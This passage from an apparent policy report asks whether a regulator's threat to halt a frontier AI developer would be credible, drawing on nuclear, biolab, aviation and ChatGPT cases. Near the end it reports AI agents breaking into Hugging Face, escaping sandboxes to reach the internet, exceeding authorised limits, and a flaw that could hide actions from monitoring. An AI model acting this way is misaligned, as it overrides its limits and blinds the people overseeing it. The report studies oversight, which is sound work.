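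Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the bills would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal safety review was in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Developers had passed that threshold by 2023, so the pause would probably affect every leading company. A regulator would not have to single out one of them, but the economic cost would be far larger than with the Fable 5 suspension.

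Some of these powers have support in the industry. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A licensing law could provide that protection by stating the grounds for a suspension, the evidence the regulator needs and the conditions for lifting it.

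None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump prefers light regulation and can veto a bill (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all the Democrats backed a licensing law, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

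## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In four of the six main cases (Peach Bottom, Texas A&M, Fort Detrick and OpenAI in Italy), a regulator ordered the organisation to stop. The owners of Davis-Besse and Millstone shut their reactors without an order, and the NRC then controlled when they could reopen. A dash in the table stands for a missing figure.

| | Peach Bottom | Davis-Besse | Millstone | Texas A&M | Fort Detrick | ChatGPT in Italy |
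|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | Tip about sleeping operators | Cracks at similar reactors, then a cavity in the lid | Engineer's complaint about fuel handling | Activists' request for records | Bad inspections and two containment failures | Press reports of a data leak |
| Evidence | Direct | Indirect until the shutdown | Clear breaches, uncertain danger | Clear, from the university's records | Direct | Clear facts, disputed law |
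| Who could replace the output | Other power plants | Other power plants | Other power plants | Other laboratories, in part | Very few laboratories | Other online tools, in part |
| Who bore the cost | Owners, perhaps customers | Mainly the owner | Owner; customers' share unclear | University and its scientists | Army and its research | OpenAI and Italian users |
| Length | 26 and 32 months | About 25 months | Over two years, over three years, and for good | At least six months | Four months in full, eight in all | 29 days |
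| What ended it | New managers, then a vote of the commissioners | Repairs, new managers, NRC approval | Outside checks, then votes of the commissioners | CDC's permission | CDC's approval, in stages | New privacy notice, opt-out and age check |
| Fine | $1.25 million | $5.45 million, plus $28 million to avoid prosecution | $2.1 million | $1 million | None known | €15 million, later annulled |
| Cost of being closed | About $250 million | About $640 million | – | – | – | – |

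The NRC's fine equalled 0.5% of the company's closure costs at Peach Bottom and 0.9% at Davis-Besse.

Fort Detrick is the only case in which the regulator's own inspections supplied most of the evidence. The Peach Bottom, Millstone, Texas A&M and Italian inquiries each began with a tip, a complaint, a records request or a news story, and the Davis-Besse inquiry began with cracks that operators found at another plant. A licensee's chance of being stopped therefore depends a good deal on whether someone outside the regulator reports a problem.

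How long a stop lasts seems to depend more on what the licensee has to change than on how much harm it did. Operators sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom caused no accident, but replacing the plant's managers and satisfying the NRC took far longer than changing OpenAI's sign-up process.

### When regulators stop a licensee

Regulators have sometimes shut down or suspended licensees without plain evidence of present danger. They had such evidence at Peach Bottom and Fort Detrick, but the NRC's 1979 orders guarded against an unlikely earthquake, and CDC suspended Texas A&M more than a year after the worker's infection. In these cases the regulator could establish the failure while the licensee was still operating, by watching a control room, checking a calculation or reading a university's files. At Davis-Besse, the NRC wanted to confirm a leak before ordering a shutdown, but it could confirm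 one only by shutting the reactor down.

All six organisations could also stop safely. A reactor in cold shutdown is less dangerous than one at full power, and pathogens can stay in a locked freezer. This was also true of Davis-Besse, so it cannot explain why the NRC held back there. A safe way to stop may still be necessary before a regulator will order one, but none of the six cases tests that. The closest is the diagnostic exemption in FSAP's February 2021 letter, which allowed a partial stop where a complete one might have hurt people.

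Regulators sometimes shut down a licensee even when few others can supply what it supplies. FSAP closed the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, which had few substitutes, while the NRC let FirstEnergy keep running even though it could buy replacement electricity. How soon people feel the loss may matter more. Delayed vaccine research harms people years later, if at all, and ChatGPT was four months old when Italians lost access to it. None of the six stops took away something that many people needed that week and could not get elsewhere.

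The regulators that ordered work to stop could do so without first asking a court or another agency. FSAP's record suggests that this independence matters, because FSAP must rely on another office to seek fines, and known fines are about as rare as full suspensions. Davis-Besse shows that legal power alone is not enough, since NRC staff dropped an order there even though the agency's lawyers had no objection to it.

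A regulator might also find it easier to stop one licensee among many. The NRC had 107 licensed reactors in 1987 and could do without the two it shut down at Peach Bottom. But it had about as many in 2001, when it let Davis-Besse keep running, and regulators stopped the Army's laboratory and OpenAI even though each had few equals. The 1979 orders support the idea a little, because the NRC stopped five reactors and then let more than a dozen other plants with the same flaw keep running, though the flaw was less extensive at many of them.

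The regulator's loss of trust in the licensee fits the record better than most of these conditions. The regulator had stopped believing the licensee at Peach Bottom, at Texas A&M and at the laboratory that FSAP suspended in March 2021, whereas the NRC still regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer. But distrust does not always make a regulator halt operations. The NRC left both Peach Bottom reactors running in 2007, even though managers had tolerated sleeping guards. The 1979 orders did not depend on anyone's honesty.

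Davis-Besse could stop safely, had substitutes and many peers, and faced a regulator with full legal power. But the NRC could not get proof without a shutdown, and at the time it had not recognised any reason to disbelieve the company. The owner's costs may also have influenced the decision. With six cases and six conditions, almost any explanation can be made to fit, so these are hypotheses to test on other cases.

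### Becker: a small chance of a large loss

*Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1968), gave the standard account of how a rare penalty can deter. Becker started from the fact that enforcement costs money, so no government catches every offender. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises his argument that society loses both from crime and from fighting it, and that the best policy sets the severity of punishment and the chance of conviction to minimise the total loss.

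To a first approximation, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of penalty

If a reactor owner thinks a violation carries a 50% chance of a $175,000 fine, the NRC's base amount for a Level III violation at a power reactor, the expected penalty is $87,500. If the same violation instead carries a one in 1,000 chance of a two-year closure that costs $640 million, as the one at Davis-Besse did, the expected penalty is $640,000, more than seven times as much. The two expected penalties would be equal if the chance of closure were about one in 7,300.

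The NRC's record supports a similar conclusion. The agency has ordered about one reactor shut for misconduct in every 2,430 reactor-years. At $640 million per reactor shut, the expected cost averages about $263,000 per reactor per year, which is more than the owner would lose by paying a Level III fine every year. This average is far below the expected cost for a badly run plant, such as one whose crews sleep on the night shift, because it includes well-run plants that have almost no chance of such an order.

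This calculation assumes that owners know the odds and care only about the average result. An executive who likes to gamble will respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, and one who expects to leave the company before anyone notices the problem may do the same. Owners also have to believe the chance is above zero, but the last known shutdown order dates from 1987.

A more serious difficulty is that regulators may be less willing to use a sanction the more it hurts. If making a penalty 10 times larger makes the regulator 20 times less likely to impose it, the expected penalty falls by half.

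### Ayres and Braithwaite: the enforcement pyramid

The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite discuss this difficulty in *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They observe that some agencies have only one effective power, to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that the agency can hardly ever do it, and because the station knows this, very strict law can produce weak regulation.

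One proposal is for regulators to arrange their sanctions as a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the base, where the regulator tries to persuade the firm to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or suspension, and finally revokes the licence. Each step is only a little harsher than the last, so the regulator can plausibly threaten to take it. The possibility of losing their licence gives firms a reason to settle matters near the bottom of the pyramid.

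The rule for moving up and down comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains most in a single round by cheating, but both do better over time if they keep cooperating. A good strategy for the regulator is tit for tat, in which it cooperates first, punishes a firm that cheats, and forgives it as soon as it complies. Becker's offender responds to the expected penalty, but Ayres and Braithwaite think many managers obey the law because it is the law. Treating those managers as crooks can destroy their goodwill, but trusting everybody makes it easy for cheats to take advantage.

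They keep closure in the pyramid partly for firms that don't respond to incentives at all. Inspectors told Braithwaite of nursing-home owners who resented instructions so much that they let the government put them out of business, and a fine cannot protect residents from owners like that.

The evidence for the pyramid is mixed. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, describes a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and the oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig. He suggests that such agencies can be gentle because firms fear what they could do, but admits that his data cannot show whether they achieved their goals. His website lists later research that supports the theory, including a 2016 review of studies on deterring corporate crime, but as the theory's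 author he is not a neutral judge of which studies to list.

The NRC's approach to enforcement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. GAO told Congress in 2006 that the agency applies "increasing levels of regulatory attention" as a plant's problems become more severe. But Peach Bottom fits the theory poorly. The NRC had fined the company repeatedly and had the power to close the plant, yet operators kept sleeping on duty. Ayres and Braithwaite could reply that the NRC should have moved to a tougher penalty instead of repeating the fines. FSAP, by contrast, cannot itself impose fines before it resorts to suspension.

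GAO advised the NRC to publish guidelines on when it would close a plant. Ayres and Braithwaite, however, argue that uncertainty can help a regulator, because even a large company with good lawyers struggles to work out which sanctions it faces, which lets the regulator bluff. The Davis-Besse case supports GAO's advice. FirstEnergy was ready to give way while the NRC's staff hesitated, so written guidelines might have helped the staff more than the company.

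### What research finds at nuclear plants

Both theories predict that the prospect of detection and punishment changes behaviour. This is hard to test, because an inspector's count of violations depends on both how many the plant committed and what share of them the inspector noticed. If a plant commits ten violations and the inspector has a 40% chance of noticing each, the average count is four, the same as with five violations and an 80% chance.

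Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to try to separate how often violations occurred from how often inspectors detected them. His model allowed for violations that inspectors missed and for violations that lasted from one inspection to the next. He used it to compare detection rates among inspectors and to examine whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, read his findings as evidence that monitoring improves compliance, but they call his statistical assumptions rather arbitrary because no economic theory supports them.

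Regulators also watch bad plants more closely, so inspections and violations can rise together even if inspections help. Bizet and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying France, where one company owns every reactor (58 at the time) and local commissions monitor each plant and report to the public. The commissions' yearly budgets ranged from about €5,000 to more than €190,000. The researchers used errors in local governments' revenue forecasts, which can change a commission's budget but should be unrelated to how well the plant is run.

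They then compared automatic shutdowns with other incidents, which managers have more choice about reporting. A plant cannot hide an automatic shutdown, because its electricity output changes, so a fall in these shutdowns would suggest better safety. For 2008 to 2015, the researchers found no significant improvement in safety, but an extra €2,000 a year for a commission raised compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%.

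An earlier version of the study used the number of Green party candidates in place of forecast errors. *Comment on “Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring”* (Chabé-Ferret, 2017) reports that this version also found better reporting and no deterrence. A 2020 version, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, used data going back to 1978 and found little or no direct effect on safety. These results provide little evidence about the threat of closure, since the commissions cannot punish anyone. They do suggest that a rise in reported incidents may reflect better reporting rather than a decline in safety.

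Two American studies suggest that a regulator's attention can improve plants' performance as well as their reporting. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2024) found more safety incidents at plants farther from the NRC's regional office, even though every plant has resident inspectors. The NRC sends less experienced inspectors to the distant plants, and the study finds that this reduces employees' emergency training. *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992), a draft report for the NRC, compared the performance of 58 plants in 1985 and 1986 with their performance over the next two years. Past performance predicted later performance most consistently. Improvement was more likely where the NRC had identified problems and the owner had money to spend on them. If that is right, a penalty large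 enough to leave the owner short of money could slow the repairs it is meant to encourage.

The study most closely related to the threat of closure is about plant ownership. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes at the plants that were sold with changes at the others, and found that safety improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners. The safety measures included unplanned power changes, fires, workers' radiation exposure and escalated enforcement actions.

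Hausman's explanation resembles Becker's model. An owner that sells at market prices loses its profit whenever the plant is down, so it has more reason to avoid the failures that lead to long closures. In an article about the study, she cautions that this mechanism depends heavily on a regulator that can shut unsafe plants. It might also fail at a plant about to close for good, whose owner has little future profit to protect.

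Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller effect when they repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they regarded as errors in data and method. The effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only earlier years. Their result still does not support the fear that profit-seeking owners would run less safe plants.

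Close monitoring probably improves reporting and may improve training. There is less evidence that penalties make reactors safer. None of these studies measures the effect of a shutdown order, and there have been too few orders for statistical analysis to be useful.

### The stops that regulators considered and dropped

Most of the six cases are well known because a stop happened, so they are a poor guide to how often regulators consider stopping a licensee and decide against it. A record of four ordered stops could come from a bold regulator that considered five or a timid one that considered 200.

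Davis-Besse shows how easily a dropped order can stay hidden. If the reactor's lid had been sound, the draft order would probably have stayed in the agency's files, and the episode would have looked like an ordinary agreement to inspect a few weeks early. FSAP is even harder to check because it withholds the names even of the laboratories it suspends.

Counts of recorded violations do not show how often staff discussed or drafted a shutdown order. GAO reported that NRC inspectors found 12,170 violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, a period with no known shutdown order. Most of the violations were surely too minor to justify one. Some possible cases may never have been discussed at all. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a watchdog group sharply critical of the NRC, cites a 1993 inspector general's report in which inspectors complained that they had been discouraged from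 finding violations.

Successful threats can be just as hard to see, because an owner that fears closure may never commit the violation. Deterred violations would mean that the power to stop operations works better than the number of orders suggests, while dropped orders would mean that it works worse. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to start with every serious violation in a given period, whatever happened next, and check internal records for the sanctions the staff had considered.

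## Whether a threat to stop a leading AI developer would be believed

A threat to stop a leading AI developer is credible only if the developer believes the regulator would still carry it out after being ignored, when backing down would be easier for almost everyone. When Italy stopped ChatGPT in 2023, few businesses had built anything on it. Thousands now rely on OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies know that a regulator would hesitate to cut those customers off.

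### How much depends on the largest developers

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's figures are less certain. A source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in late September.

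More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Of those customers, 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, passed $100,000.

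Spending is only a rough guide to dependence, and $100,000 a year is trivial for a Fortune 500 company. If Anthropic's model Claude disappeared, a firm whose programmers use it to write code would work more slowly, while a firm whose product sends every customer's question to Claude would have nothing to sell until it connected another model. The published figures do not distinguish between these two kinds of customer.

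Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Figures for government use are less complete. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Federal agencies were among the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave investors at large a stake in its survival. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first trading day. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Many people hold such funds for retirement without choosing the companies in them.

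### Why a developer might not believe the threat

A complete stop would immediately hurt customers who had broken no rule. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, argues that companies have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so deeply into the systems that test and release their software that they cannot easily switch to another model. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to fade within months but switching costs to last. That judgment is about customers in normal times, though, and a company that would not change supplier to save some money might do so in a week if the service shut down.

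There are also few developers of comparable ability, and governments buy from them. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026), an opinion piece, imagines AI so embedded in banking, health care and defence that its developers become too big to fail. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, the Democratic senator Schiff (2026) wants Congress to declare in advance that taxpayers will not rescue AI companies or their investors. He is writing about a financial collapse, but such a declaration may also make a regulator hesitate to impose a long stop, which might destroy a developer that nobody will rescue.

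Many opponents of a slowdown point to China. The Times Leader editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* argues that holding back American innovation would not hinder China's ambitions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Stopping every American developer for eight months could use up most or all of that lead. The argument is much weaker against stopping one company, since its American rivals would keep working.

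President Trump has said he does not want to slow the industry. In late September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Large developers can also appeal to him directly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A developer might reasonably expect the White House to overrule an official who tried to stop it.

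### Why it might believe the threat

The same president's Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's two newest models three months earlier, so American developers cannot assume that the government would never act. But the department had not published the conditions for such an order. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. It is also a poor deterrent, because a company that cannot tell what would trigger a stop has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the White House and a weaker one to improve its safeguards.

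Customers move between developers. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing, and that some freely available models were just as good. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because users disliked several of its models. If customers can leave over quality or price, many could also leave because of a government order.

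Rivals might not have enough computing capacity to take on all of a stopped developer's customers at once. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and no competitor is likely to keep that much capacity idle. Switching to a rival also wouldn't help if every developer's models had the same flaw. The regulator would then have to stop every developer or, as the NRC did with the piping error of 1979, stop the worst affected and let the others keep operating while they fixed it.

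A regulator can avoid most of this harm by forbidding new training runs or releases while letting customers keep using existing models, as in a partial suspension of a laboratory. This would hurt the developer far more than its customers. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do so. A halt to training is therefore a serious threat, and a regulator could carry it out without cutting off a hospital or a bank.

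Some developers have asked for a power of this kind. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested on 30 November that the government should be able to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. A company that has publicly asked for such a power would find it awkward to call its use illegitimate, though it could still argue that the regulator had the facts wrong, as Anthropic did in June. It would also find an order that applied only to itself harder to accept than a rule that bound its competitors too.

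### The companies' own pauses in 2026

Both companies stopped some of their own work in 2026. Most of the stops affected training. This included pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data, and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it improves by trial and error.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
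| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
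| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the August pauses, which came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The 11-day pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training.

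OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described its summer pause and announced a halt to outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

Amodei said Anthropic's later delay was mainly to give the company time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The delay was not a response to an incident, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

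Neither company has published what these stops cost, but the damage to sales cannot have been severe. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter that included its summer pause, and OpenAI told investors in October that its growth had accelerated. Both companies kept selling their existing products throughout. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can halt training for a few weeks and start again without losing its business. It is weak evidence about a six-month halt, which could leave the company a model generation behind its competitors.

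A voluntary pause is also weak evidence about a compelled one because the company can choose a time when stopping does it little harm, and it decides when the problem is solved. When OpenAI announced that it had resumed training, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had just reported other weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

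*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that it had delayed training, since nobody else saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The author still believes the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay, but investors evidently did not panic. They might react very differently to a government order, which would show that the company had lost control of its timetable.

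The pauses also are not evidence about developers that did not stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A developer that thinks its rivals will not pause has a reason to end its pause early. An order that covered all developers could remove that reason.

### Fines and stops compared with revenue

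Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. The NRC's maximum fine for one violation on one day, $372,240, is 0.3% of that daily revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue averaged $184 million a day, and the same fine is 0.2% of that. At the third-quarter rate, the company's revenue would equal each penalty in the time shown.

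| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| NRC base fine for a Level III violation at a power reactor | $175,000 | 82 seconds |
| NRC maximum per violation, per day | $372,240 | 3 minutes |
| California SB 53 maximum per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch bill, for each day of defying an emergency order | $20 million | 2 hours 36 minutes |

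The fine in the Kill Switch bill is meant to make a developer obey an order to shut down, but it would not be enough on its own. A company with Anthropic's revenue could keep running, pay $20 million a day and still have 89% of that revenue. Its directors would have other reasons to obey, such as the risk that a court would hold them in contempt.

Fines based on turnover are harder to ignore. The EU AI Act's maximum of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue for a company with steady sales. But the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours companies that grow quickly. If a developer's daily revenue is now five times last year's average, the maximum fine equals only about two days of current revenue.

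A complete stop would cost far more. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $11 billion of revenue in 60 days and about $47 billion in 253 days, the length of Fort Detrick's restrictions. It could probably survive a 60-day stop and perhaps a 253-day one. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised another $107.3 billion in November. But it has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. If many customers left during the stop and never came back, those commitments could ruin the company later.

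### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models with aircraft in arguing for compulsory testing. Aviation also offers the best-known case of a regulator stopping a product that many other businesses relied on. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and did not let it fly again until 18 November 2020. Airlines had 387 in service and had planned their schedules around more. They cancelled flights, kept older aircraft for longer and claimed compensation from Boeing.

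Boeing survived the grounding of the MAX, which it estimated in January 2020 would cost more than $18 billion. In 2021 it agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about 1.3% of that estimate, along with much larger sums in compensation. As with the reactors, being unable to operate cost far more than the fine. The FAA had stopped only one model of aircraft, so Boeing could still sell its other airliners and its military equipment. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before the MAX could return, so the agency had the same kind of control over restart that the NRC had at Davis-Besse.

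The Boeing 737 MAX case supports the view that a regulator can stop a major product of a company the government needs, but the timing is less encouraging. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, yet it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, both before the United States did. An AI developer could conclude that the American government will stop an important product once people have died and other countries have acted first.

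Stopping an AI model is easier than grounding the MAX in one respect, because many of the model's users can switch to another in days or weeks. Airlines could not replace the MAX quickly because Airbus had years of orders to fill. But a stop is harder in another respect, because a developer's products may all run on the same few models, while Boeing's other aircraft did not share the MAX's faulty system.

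### Designs for a stop that a regulator could use

A regulator with several steps available is more believable than one that can only close the whole company. The steps could be these, with the least disruptive for customers first:

| Step | Who bears the first cost | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Bar a new model from research on its successors | Developer | Development too fast for people to check |
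| Hold back a release | Developer | Public misuse of the new model |
| Halt a training run | Developer | Accidents in training, and a more dangerous model |
| Withdraw the newest model and restore the previous one | Customers who have switched | Further misuse through the developer's service |
| Stop the whole service | All customers | Misuse of any model through that service |

A milder penalty has to be more believable to deter as much. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by ignoring a safety condition. If the penalty is a 30-day stop that costs it $5.5 billion, the developer should comply if it sees more than a 9% chance of the stop. If the penalty is a delayed release that costs it $1 billion, the chance has to exceed 50%. The delayed release therefore deters better only if the regulator is more than 5.5 times as likely to impose it, which seems plausible when the 30-day stop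 would cut off thousands of businesses.

Another design would make a waiting period routine. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new model that "advances the frontier" in research on more capable successors, and Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

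The reactor cases suggest a better reason to expect a compulsory wait after every major training run to work. The NRC had the most power over plants that were already shut, and the wait would put an AI regulator in the same position without anyone having to decide to stop a company. The developer could continue its other work in the meantime, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would shorten its lead over China by less than that.

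Required approval also has weaknesses. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports required risk reports and outside tests but sees little to stop a determined company from gaming them. The regulator could also approve everything or favour some companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers could afford fixed costs that start-ups could not. Congress could answer part of Sacks's objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as the laws in California and New York broadly do, but some of the smaller models left out may also be dangerous.

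Continuity plans would protect customers if a regulator stopped a developer. Large American banks must already give regulators plans for how they could fail without bringing down others, and EU rules require financial firms to prepare a way out of contracts with important technology suppliers. An AI law could require each frontier developer to keep an older, approved model ready to take over, as Opus 4.8 largely could when Fable 5 went offline. It could also require hospitals, banks and government agencies to test a second supplier every year. These measures would cost money, and customers might get worse results during a switch. But a regulator that had watched a successful drill would have less reason to fear stopping a developer, so the developer would have more reason to believe the threat.

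### Where the threat would fail

A regulator cannot recall a model once its weights are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, whatever happens to the developer. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, which helps to explain why Anthropic delayed training to protect its weights. If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, the regulator has to act before release.

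A developer could also move a training run to a data centre in another country if it had enough chips there, because a training run, unlike a reactor, consists largely of files. An order would therefore have to cover the company's work everywhere, as the June restrictions did. The United States can enforce such an order against a company with its headquarters, staff and bank accounts in California. A smaller country can usually only block the service at home, and even the United States cannot stop a Chinese developer this way.

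The hardest problem may be agreeing that there is a danger. Nobody defended operators sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom. But Anthropic and the administration could not agree on how dangerous the Fable 5 jailbreak was, and Amazon, which had reported it, also sold rival models, as Fortune (2026) points out. A regulator that must prove how much harm a model could do will often face a dispute between experts, and regulatory staff hesitated over Davis-Besse even though they had stronger evidence.

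A regulator can more easily prove that an agent reached the internet from a sealed research system, or that the developer hid the incident or reported it late, than that a catastrophe was close. A law could make such failures sufficient grounds for halting training. The NRC's policy already allows a shutdown on similar grounds.

This approach depends on outside evaluators having access. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI gave them access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi reports that they have so far given less, partly to protect trade secrets. A licensing law could make that access a condition of the licence, so that a regulator could stop a developer for refusing it.
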